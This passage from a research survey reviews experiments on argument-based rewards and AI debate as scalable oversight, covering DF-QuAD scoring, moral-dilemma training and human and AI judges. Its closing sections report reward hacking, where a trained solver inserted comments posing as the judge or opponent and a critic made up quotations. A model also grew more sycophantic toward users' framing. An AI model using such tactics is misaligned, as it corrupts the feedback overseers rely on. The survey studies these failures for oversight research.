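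The most useful result is that debaters trained with an opponent held up much better against an adversary. With six facts picked at random, the judge preferred the clinician's actual treatment to a random alternative 65% of the time. When a trained debater picked all six in favour of the clinician's treatment, this rose to almost 90%. That number measures persuasion more than accuracy, because the debater argued only for the right side. Sukovic and Radanovic then trained an adversary to argue for the wrong treatment. When it faced a debater trained alone, the judge preferred the clinician's treatment only 38% of the time. When it faced debaters trained with an opponent, the figure stayed at about 85%. The comparison slightly favours the second kind of debater, which alternated with the adversary and could respond, while the first had to present all its evidence before the adversary began.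 Even so, the drop to 38% is a strong warning about rewarding a model for a convincing case that nobody contests.

The experiment still relies on pairwise preferences. The judge is a Bradley-Terry model trained on artificial comparisons, for which Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that a human judge would always prefer what the clinician did. No fact in the debate attacks another, and no argumentation semantics computes the verdict. The debaters also can't make false claims, since every move is a true entry in the record, whereas a language model that writes its own arguments could.

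### ArgRank

In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I* (2023), Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tried to compute a reward from free-form debates between language models. They considered Dung's framework but rejected it as a training signal because its verdicts are all or nothing. A model that writes a slightly better reply usually gets the same reward as before, so training can't reinforce small improvements. This is a good reason to prefer numerical semantics for training.

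The alternative, ArgRank, uses a small language model trained to recognise whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. This model gives every ordered pair of statements a weight from 0 for a clear attack to 1 for clear support, with 0.5 for no relation. ArgRank then applies PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. Each statement repeatedly passes its authority to the others in proportion to the weights, and a side's score is the average authority of its statements. A model called DebateGPT was trained on this score by debating copies of itself.

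In this scheme, an attack passes on less authority than a neutral remark but takes none away. In the warfarin graph, for example, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 and PageRank's usual setting (15% of the authority spread evenly at each step), the side that favours B scores 0.61 out of 1. It still scores 0.55 without a2, the reply to objection a1. B wins either way, so a debater would gain little from answering a1.

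Bricman and colleagues also tested ArgRank on 35 debates written by ChatGPT, each with a winner chosen by majority vote among three members of the team. ArgRank picked the same winner 54% of the time, close to chance. When they encoded the arguments by hand in ASPIC+, a system that also models how an argument follows from its premises, the grounded extension matched the human verdict 80% of the time. That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, since the person encoding a debate also decided which premises outweigh which. The weights were also a weakness. On a test of distinguishing valid inferences from a common fallacy, the largest of the sentence-comparison models did no better than chance and the smallest did best.

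A model can't learn much about winning, let alone about truth, from a reward that barely tracks who won. Bricman later called the preliminary results poor and proposed replacing ArgRank with standard argumentation methods applied to automatically encoded graphs. Today's much better language models would surely supply better weights, but they wouldn't change how PageRank treats an attack.

### Learning how strong an argument is

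Inference-time argumentation, which Freedman and colleagues introduced in May 2026, is the most direct test of a semantics in training. It builds on the untrained Argumentative LLMs from the comparison tests, but the language model writes as many arguments as it can, a trained scoring model gives them their base scores, and the claim always starts with a score of 0.5. The claim counts as true if its final score is at least 2/3, false if it is at most 1/3, and uncertain in between.

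The arguments attack or support only the claim, never each other. With a neutral claim, DF-QuAD then reduces to

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + v^+ - v^-\right)$$

where $v^+$ and $v^-$ are the combined support and attack. So this is a weighted list of points for and against, with no way to show that one point answers another.

Freedman and colleagues trained the scoring model and the argument writer separately. The scoring model first learns to imitate the scores that the untrained language model gives when asked. It then learns from 1,000 claims with known labels, by minimising the squared difference between the final strength and a target of 1 for true, 0.5 for uncertain and 0 for false. Individual arguments don't need strength labels, because DF-QuAD is differentiable: small changes in the base scores cause smooth changes in the final strength, so the training algorithm can trace an error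 in the verdict back to the scores that caused it.

For example, the claim "It is safe to combine ibuprofen with warfarin" is false. Suppose the supporting argument, that pharmacies sell ibuprofen without a prescription, has a score of 0.3, and the attacking argument, that the combination makes bleeding more likely, has a score of 0.8. The claim's final strength is then 0.25, and the penalty is $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the supporting argument's score and raising the attacking argument's score.

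The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. One test set, TFU, has 750 claims, split equally among true, false and uncertain. The other, AVeriTeC, has 1,746 claims that fact-checkers had examined. Most of these are false, so the study calculates accuracy separately for each label and averages across the three labels. Guessing would score about 33% on either set.

| Method | TFU | AVeriTeC |
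|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, trained on correct labels | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning on labels | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, every score 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Arguments, untrained scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Trained writer, untrained scores | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Trained scorer, learned from GPT-5's arguments | 67.7% | 46.0% |
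| Trained scorer, learned from Qwen's arguments, extra training goals | 59.0% | 47.1% |
| Trained writer and trained scorer (GPT-5's arguments) | 66.8% | 45.8% |

With a scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments, the argumentative method gained 9 points on TFU and 5 on AVeriTeC over untrained scores. Most of this gain came from training through DF-QuAD, since the same scorer had reached only 58.8% on TFU and 41.0% on AVeriTeC after the imitation stage. Freedman and colleagues had selected this scorer as the best on separate validation data, so its TFU score isn't just the highest of several by chance.

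After training, the argumentative method performed about as well as answering directly. It led by 1.8 points on TFU, or about 14 claims, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (64.3–71.2% against 62.4–69.2%). On AVeriTeC, the best argumentative variant was 1.4 points behind the best direct one, again well within the margin of error. This is still an improvement on the untrained method, which was clearly worse than answering directly. The argumentative method also produces a verdict that a person can recompute and contest.

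The gain wasn't very stable. Adding two more training goals, giving paraphrases similar scores and ranking better arguments higher, lowered that scorer from 67.7% to 58.4% on TFU. A scorer trained on the same combination of goals, but with the quadratic energy semantics instead of DF-QuAD, reached 68.0%. With Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, the best trained scorers did better than the untrained ones but worse than direct answers on both test sets (51.7% against 52.4% on TFU, and 40.4% against 44.4% on AVeriTeC).

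### Whether the scores still measure arguments

Learning scores from verdicts has a less obvious drawback. When a claim is false, training raises the score of every argument against it, sound or silly. The scorer can still learn the difference if silly arguments appear on the losing side often enough. But because its input includes the claim as well as the argument, it can more easily judge whether the claim is true and give every argument on the losing side a low score. The scores in the graph would then just restate the model's direct judgment of the claim.

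Freedman and colleagues didn't test for this, but one of their checks is suggestive. They had GPT-5 write sets of four arguments in descending order of quality, and measured how well each scorer recovered the order, where 1 is perfect agreement. The untrained scores reached 0.88. After training through DF-QuAD, agreement fell to 0.71 for the scorer that was most accurate on TFU, and to 0.53 for its counterpart trained on Qwen's arguments. Adding the extra training goals raised agreement above 0.9 but returned accuracy on TFU to near the untrained level. Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the synthetic data may explain part of the fall in agreement.

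Under DF-QuAD, the scorer that gave the best verdicts on TFU was worse than an untrained model at telling good arguments from bad. This matters a lot for oversight, because a pharmacist who inspects the warfarin graph will read 0.8 next to "the combination makes bleeding more likely" as a judgement of that argument. If the number instead reflects the model's judgement of the claim, correcting the number would change the verdict without fixing the mistake. A simple check would be to insert a foolish argument for the correct side and see whether it gets a high score.

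### Rewarding the model that writes the arguments

To train the writer, Freedman and colleagues sampled two sets of arguments for each claim, scored them with a fixed scorer, and made the set with the higher reward more probable. The reward depends on the correct label and the final strength $v$, with thresholds $\alpha = 1/3$ and $\beta = 2/3$:

$$r(\text{True}, v) = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } v \geq \beta \\ 200\,\dfrac{v}{\beta} - 100 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

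$$r(\text{False}, v) = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } v \leq \alpha \\ 200\,\dfrac{1 - v}{1 - \alpha} - 100 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$r(\text{Uncertain}, v) = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } \alpha \leq v \leq \beta \\ 100 - 200\,\dfrac{\alpha - v}{\alpha} & \text{if } v < \alpha \\ 100 - 200\,\dfrac{v - \beta}{1 - \beta} & \text{if } v > \beta \end{cases}$$

Any strength that gives the right verdict earns a reward of 100, and the reward falls linearly to −100 as the strength moves to the wrong extreme. Unlike Dung's verdicts, this reward gives partial credit for getting closer to the right verdict. Output that the program can't split into arguments earns −1,000.

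For the false claim about ibuprofen and warfarin, the two arguments above lead to a strength of 0.25 and the full reward of 100. If the writer leaves out the danger of bleeding, the strength rises to 0.65 and the reward drops to 5. If a model were rewarded simply for a high final strength, omitting a decisive objection like this one would instead raise its reward.

However, the reward favors one-sided arguments. Suppose a claim is true, with a support of 0.6 and a fair objection of 0.4. Its strength is 0.6 and the reward is 80. Without the objection, the strength is 0.8 and the reward is 100. The writer does best by working out the answer first and then arguing mainly for that side. This is fine for accuracy, but a reader who wants the best case against the verdict may not find it.

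The reward changed accuracy little. With untrained scores, it raised accuracy by 0.6 points on TFU and 2 points on AVeriTeC. Combined with the best scorer, it lowered accuracy by about a point on TFU, perhaps because the scorer had never seen arguments like the trained writer's. Training the writer took 11 to 19 hours on three processors, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for the main stage of training the scorer. Two samples per claim also provide a weak training signal, and Freedman and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test more settings. The small gain could therefore be due more to limited computing power than to the idea itself.

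All the labels in this experiment are truth values. A dataset of pairwise preferences has none, but a developer could adapt the method by computing one strength for "A is a good reply" and another for "B is a good reply", then putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula. The strengths would need rescaling, because they can differ by at most 1, which is too little to express a strong preference. The scorer would then learn from people's choices which arguments matter, and would have the same ambiguity between safety and hedging as those choices.

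### Rewarding arguments for their quality

Without a correct answer to check against, a developer may be tempted to reward the arguments themselves. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) based the reward only partly on arguments. They trained two small Llama models on tasks from scientific papers and peer reviews, such as deciding whether a sentence supports a claim. The model earns points for a correct answer, for reasoning consistent with that answer, for using the source text, and for correct formatting. The total is then multiplied by a factor that is low when the reasoning is short or has little in common with the source, and reasoning that has nothing in common with the source loses at least half its reward.

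This experiment is a useful contrast because it involves no graph. The reinforcement learning stage improved the 3-billion-parameter model on all four tasks that involved recognising arguments, but it made the 1-billion-parameter model worse at classifying evidence. Scoring against correct answers limits, to some extent, how much reward a model can get for fluency alone, since a fluent argument for the wrong answer loses points. That safeguard is missing for many moral questions, and for many questions about which reply is better, because they have no answer key.

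In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested what happens when argument quality is the only standard. They hoped that a model that argues better would also judge better. They took 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and had a small Gemma 4 model argue each one from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism.

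For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers. The same model then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, after reasoning through 15 aspects of argument quality. If it changed its mind when the order changed, the comparison counted as a tie. A version of the Bradley-Terry formula with room for ties turned the results into a strength $s$ for each answer:

$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}$$

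Here $\nu$ is greater than 1, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If $\nu$ were 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. The reward was each answer's strength, minus a penalty for answers longer than the others in the group. This reward is still a pairwise preference signal, but the preferences come from the model instead of an annotator.

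On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, the judge agreed with them 78.5% of the time when it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, and 93% of the time when people had a strong preference. A much larger Gemma model did only slightly better, at 80.4%, although the smaller judge left a third of the pairs unresolved.

### Effects on moral judgement

The researchers then tested the trained model on other people's benchmarks. They also tried the original model with four carefully chosen examples in the prompt and no training.

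| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not comparable |

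Training made the model more decisive and more consistent. On ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the two options changed its verdict less than half as often as before. But its moral sycophancy, the tendency to side with the narrator whichever party to a conflict is telling the story, hardly changed. The trained model also accepted the user's framing more often and did slightly worse on fables, the only test here with clear right answers. The Gemma models gave very different estimates of how common framing acceptance is, but the larger one also showed an increase, from 54.3% of replies before training to 58.6% after.

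Training changed the style of the model's answers much more than the judgement in them. The model used "must" and "should" more often, used "because" and "although" less often, and wrote shorter sentences. Of all the features the researchers tracked, words like "must" had the strongest link with reward. The model adopted the same assertive style under all five ethical viewpoints, and even used less Kantian vocabulary when it argued as a Kantian.

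The judge's overall verdicts on the model's answers followed its ratings for reasonableness and logic more closely than those for rhetoric, and its prompt told it not to be influenced by length or writing style beyond what each aspect required. Style may still have affected the verdicts, because all of these ratings come from reading the text, and a confident answer that states obligations plainly may well look more reasonable. The length penalty compared each answer only with the other seven in its group, so it couldn't stop all eight from growing together, and the average answer went from 780 to 1,078 words.

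The reward didn't depend on whether the verdict was right or the user's premises were true. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one from the most readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt. They haven't tested this explanation, but it fits the results for examples without training, which produced the most decisive answers and by far the most acceptance of the user's framing.

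The evidence comes from only one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. The model judged its own answers, so a separate or stronger judge might have changed the results. Two variants, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning, became as consistent under reordering as the main version but were more sycophantic. The 3-point fall on fables is statistically clear, but the variant that trained the hidden reasoning recovered about two-thirds of it. A larger model could have more genuine moral insight for such a reward to bring out.

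### What a computed verdict could change

This experiment had no argument graph, so it doesn't show that a reward computed from one would fail in the same way. A semantics such as DF-QuAD would block one route for style to affect the reward, because once the arguments and base scores are fixed, it gives the same result whether an argument is worded with "you must" or "you might consider". But a model has to read the arguments and set the base scores, and if it gives confident wording a 0.8 and cautious wording a 0.6, style still affects the reward.

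A semantics would also give the same verdict whatever order the arguments are listed in, because order doesn't affect the calculation. After the DeepMind result, this looks like a weak advantage, since a graph that accepts a false premise will do so in any order. To catch the premise, someone has to write an argument that attacks it. Freedman and colleagues' reward encourages that argument because the correct label exposes a false claim. Without a label, the incentive would have to come from an opponent, as it did for the debaters in the sepsis study.

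An argument graph could make the priorities in these dilemmas explicit. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a logic program to check that the two duties in each dilemma could be fulfilled separately but not together. In Dung's framework, two such duties attack each other and the grounded extension accepts neither. The researchers note that their encoding can't express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, so the judge has to choose. Bench-Capon's ranking of values would state that priority. People could then dispute the ranking, which a preference for one well-written answer over another doesn't state.

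Separating the effect of the graph from the effect of the labels would require a matched experiment. The same model would act as judge in both arms. In one arm, it would pick the better of two answers. In the other, it would score individual arguments, and a semantics would compute the verdict from those scores. If the policy trained in the second arm also learned to use "must" more often and accept more false premises, the problem would be in how the judge evaluates arguments, and changing the semantics would not fix it.

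## Judge experiments: debate

In a debate experiment, two debaters argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the exchange and decides. Nobody scores the arguments or draws arrows between them. Researchers use these experiments to test whether hearing both sides helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. If it didn't, there would be little reason to expect a diagram of the same arguments to help much.

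### Debaters, consultants and judges

Experimenters have to give the debaters an advantage over the judge. Early experiments did this by hiding a text from the judge. In the design described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge, who has not, picks one of two answers to a question about it. The debaters may show the judge certified quotations from the story. Newer experiments let everyone see the whole question and use debaters that are more capable than the judge. This is closer to the problem that worries oversight researchers, in which a person has all the information and still can't tell whether the AI is right.

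The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. The talk presents consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. Zhang and colleagues note that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge.

Experimenters normally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, no better than guessing. This favours debate, because a good chatbot is right much more than half the time on most questions, so trusting it works better in practice than in the experiment. The consultant must also defend answers it would never have given. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, say this can make the baseline artificially weak, and they prefer open consultancy, in which the model argues for its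 own answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, go further and argue that the usual experiments don't generalise to methods other than debate.

Assigned consultancy is still useful because oversight matters most when the model is wrong, and a model that is wrong half the time provides many such cases.

### What a transcript leaves out

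A debate about the warfarin replies would follow a single path of attacks through the graph, from c to a1 to a2. The safer alternative (a3) would appear only if a debater raised it.

The judge must still work out which remark answers which, decide how strong each one is and combine them, without stating a rule. A judge who picks B may have weighed the arguments much as DF-QuAD would, or may have liked one debater's tone. The judge gives a choice between two answers, perhaps with a confidence rating, so the training data is still a pairwise preference.

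Real transcripts also don't always follow a single path. A debater can make several points in one turn, and in some experiments both sides write at the same time, so neither can answer the other in the opening speech.

### Early results

The first tests, in 2022, used short debates about a long text and found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had more success with a hidden text. Debate beat consultancy when skilled people did the debating, and judges were more accurate with these debaters than with weaker AI ones. The judges said human consultancies felt considerably harder to judge. Many of their mistakes in consultancy happened because consultants obscured the relevant evidence.

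In 2024, Khan and colleagues got similar results with language models as debaters, again with a hidden text. Debaters optimised for persuasiveness led judges to more accurate answers, whereas more capable consultants led them to less accurate ones. Advocates of debate hope for this pattern because it suggests that debate could improve as models do.

Debate's gains shrank when researchers stopped hiding the text from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic, among other tasks. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and it didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence. A debater can solve most of the judge's problem by quoting the decisive sentence of a hidden story, but quoting a wrong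 step in a proof helps less because the judge can already see it.

Michael and colleagues point out that judges in the 2023 experiment also began with no strong opinion. Annotators often have opinions, and the more recent studies recruited people who had them.

### COVID-19 claims

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In each session, a judge gave a first answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. Judges could question the models, which had reference sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

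| Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Consultancy, consultant right | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultancy, consultant wrong | 60.9% | 37.4% |

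Debate's overall lead of 10 points is statistically significant, but roughly three-quarters of it comes from the mainstream judges, whose accuracy fell after consultancy. For sceptics the lead was 4.7 points. According to the paper's text, a gap that large had a 20% probability of arising by chance, although a figure caption marks the same gap as significant. Each of the 68 participants judged several claims, so the sessions provide less evidence than the same number of independent sessions would.

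The two bottom rows, which combine figures from the study's breakdown of consultancy sessions, show how much depends on the 50% assignment. If the consultant is right in a share $q$ of cases and judges behave as they did here, their accuracy is

$$0.839\,q + 0.374\,(1 - q)$$

This reaches debate's 70.1% when $q$ is about 0.70. With a consultant that is right 90% of the time, the judges would score 79%, and they would do better if they believed everything it told them. The calculation is rough, because people would probably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, and a real model would make more of its errors on harder claims. But it suggests that debate's lead over consultancy in this study would disappear with a reasonably reliable model.

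For training, judges' accuracy when the consultant is wrong matters as well as their average accuracy, and it was only 37%. When a judge accepts a wrong answer in a training run, the model is rewarded for a convincing falsehood, and optimizing for that reward will produce more of them.

Debate also gave people a better sense of when they might be wrong. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Judges who always answered "50% sure" would have scored 0.25, better than the consultancy judges did. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates.

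These judgements took about 11 minutes per claim, which is a long time to spend on one binary label, even a more accurate one.

### People and models as judges in the 2026 study

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 507 decisions by human judges and more than 75,000 by AI judges. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The questions concerned little-known science and technology, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research.

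The table gives results for people and for AI judges with no planted belief. The last column is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect, corrected for running many tests.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
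| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The human gain of 16 points is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 after it. Because they started below 50%, a debate that merely confused them into guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points. If all 92 had tossed a coin at the end, the number of right answers would have differed from the expected 46 by 7 or more about one time in six.

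People's accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final gap between debate and consultancy is about 9 points, which would arise by chance about one time in four with groups this small. Comparing the changes in each group's accuracy favours debate more strongly, but the debate group also had more room to improve. This result would not be enough on its own, but together with the COVID-19 study, which found a difference in the same direction in a larger set of sessions, it is moderate evidence that debate helps people.

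Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one claim helps people judge a related claim. Accuracy on the related claims was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it (confidence interval 49% to 67%). The researchers suggest that the benefit transfers, but the data are also compatible with no transfer.

Combining several people's judgements worked better. When groups voted after reading the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion before voting didn't improve accuracy. People in discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Confident judgements were right more often. In the combined debate and discussion data, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those in which the person was at least 85% sure. A developer could train on only the confident judgements, but this would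 mean discarding almost three-quarters of them all.

### Why AI judges gain less

Apart from Gemma, the AI judges in the table could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could add little and might mislead them. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, accuracy started near 50%. Debate then raised it from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but barely changed it for Claude Sonnet 4. Among the Claude judges with a false belief, accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. The judges had been told both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a judge that kept its belief may have been following the first instruction.

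Rahman and colleagues had found almost the opposite. After debate, their AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. The two studies used different models, claims and instructions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic puzzles, where software can check the answer. One model proposed a solution, a second model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the consultant is not handicapped by being forced to argue for false answers. Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

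| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant |

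In the three pairs that gained, the second model was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairs, the second model was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which is the more useful improvement for a reward.

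Five pairs are too few to establish the cause. The paper says the judge's raw ability doesn't predict which pairs gain. A June 2026 update by the same three researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for a gain as a minimum level of judge capability. Both explanations fit the five pairs in the table reasonably well, since the strongest judge of code was also the one that gained.

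Their test of rebuttals is directly relevant to argument graphs because a rebuttal, like a2, is a reply to an objection. When they removed all the speeches after each side's opening, the judges did just as well. Han and colleagues had also found almost no gain from a second level of arguments. The two results come from different methods, but neither supports the idea that attacks on attackers improve accuracy much on questions like these.

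### Judges who expect the model to be right

Most debate experiments hide which answer the AI favours. In ordinary use, people see the chatbot's answer first and know that it is usually right, which encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this situation with 192 people and an older OpenAI model. Each person answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could question the model freely, and half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers.

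Reading both sides' arguments made no significant difference overall. Accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. Always accepting the model's answer would have given 75%, so on average the people did not improve on the model they were overseeing.

The arguments did make people less confident in the model's answers. Someone who began undecided and moved by the average amount would end up 83% sure of the model's answer without the arguments and 74% sure with them. On questions that the model got wrong, people who had read both sides were significantly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues call that analysis exploratory because they had not planned it, and the overall result implies that any such benefit was small when averaged over all the questions. People who had read both sides were also less well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 for those who had not,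 whereas Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved calibration.

In a second study, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online. They grew more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Half of the participants received structured guidance from the model, but they did no better overall.

This is a problem for any graph that an annotator fills in after seeing the chatbot's reply. The warfarin annotator would probably more readily accept an argument for the reply they expect to be right. It also limits how far the debate results apply, because a developer may have to hide which side the model really favours to get the benefits of debate. Judges may still guess the side if the chatbot is famous and they recognise its style.

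### Maps instead of transcripts

All of these judges read the arguments as ordinary text, without a map of which argument attacks which, so the experiments can't show whether such a map helps people judge. The closest evidence is about AI judges and isn't encouraging. When Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek a finished graph with scores, its decisions were less accurate than DF-QuAD's from the same graph.

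In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that disagree about an expert-level question read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the disputed premise or step that their disagreement depends on. In an argument graph, the crux would be the one contested node that decides the answer. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker model gives the verdict.

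Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. Jiang and colleagues used only questions on which one model started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, so judges did no better with debate than if they had picked between the two at random, which would score 50%.

Giving judges a clearer view of the dispute may not explain much of the improvement. If the models end up agreeing, the judge has little reason to reject their answer, and Jiang and colleagues' own analysis shows that accuracy then depends mostly on the models and only weakly on the judge. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models follow instructions and reason honestly. Letting the models settle the dispute themselves is sensible under that assumption, but a developer who wants protection against a model that misleads its judge can't assume honesty.

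A direct test would show the same arguments to one group as a transcript and to another as a map. It would have to be much larger than the 2026 study. If each person judged one debate, the test would need about 750 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 58% to 65%.

### Training models to debate

The experiments so far used debaters without further training, sometimes selecting their most persuasive speeches. Developers would want to train debaters on the judge's verdicts, but the debaters can then learn the judge's weaknesses. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt at training that didn't raise judges' accuracy significantly.

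Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained debaters through self-play, in which a model argues against copies of itself and learns from which side wins. The debates were about texts the judge couldn't see, and the training raised an AI judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. There was no such gain from training consultants, which argue without an opponent, to be convincing. We would expect this difference if having an opponent makes bad arguments less likely to win, though the gain is modest.

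The strongest baseline was double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side responds to the other. The judge therefore has the pros and cons but no attacks between them. This baseline's performance came closest to debate's, which is one more hint that much of the value lies in having both sides at all.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human annotators. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted on whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a copy of the solver, acting as a critic, first argued against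 the solution. The judge voted eight times, the solver's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received $1 - r$. The rewards did not depend on the known answers, so the researchers could use these answers to see when the judge was wrong.

In the baseline, the solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the opponent. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

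That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and the study's statistics probably overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at one problem as independent. It matters more that the accuracy lasted beyond the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

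In early debate runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critics to between 50 and 150 words, and they think judge hacking is the likely default without such limits. Argument graphs are vulnerable to many weak objections in the same way if their semantics add up attacks.

Here, rebuttals did sometimes help. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, letting the solver answer the critic kept the judge reliable for longer and improved the solver's accuracy. With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit. Elasky and colleagues tested rebuttals without training, so the findings don't conflict. Rebuttals may help more against a critic that has learned to bluff. With the weakened judge, this critic made up quotations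 and claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

### Debate and pairwise preferences as rewards

Kenton and colleagues also tried pairwise preferences. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose one as better. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. The researchers hoped the judge would be harder to fool when it saw a correct solution next to a wrong one. Instead, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. The comparisons efficiently taught the solver what the judge preferred, but those preferences depended on more than correctness.

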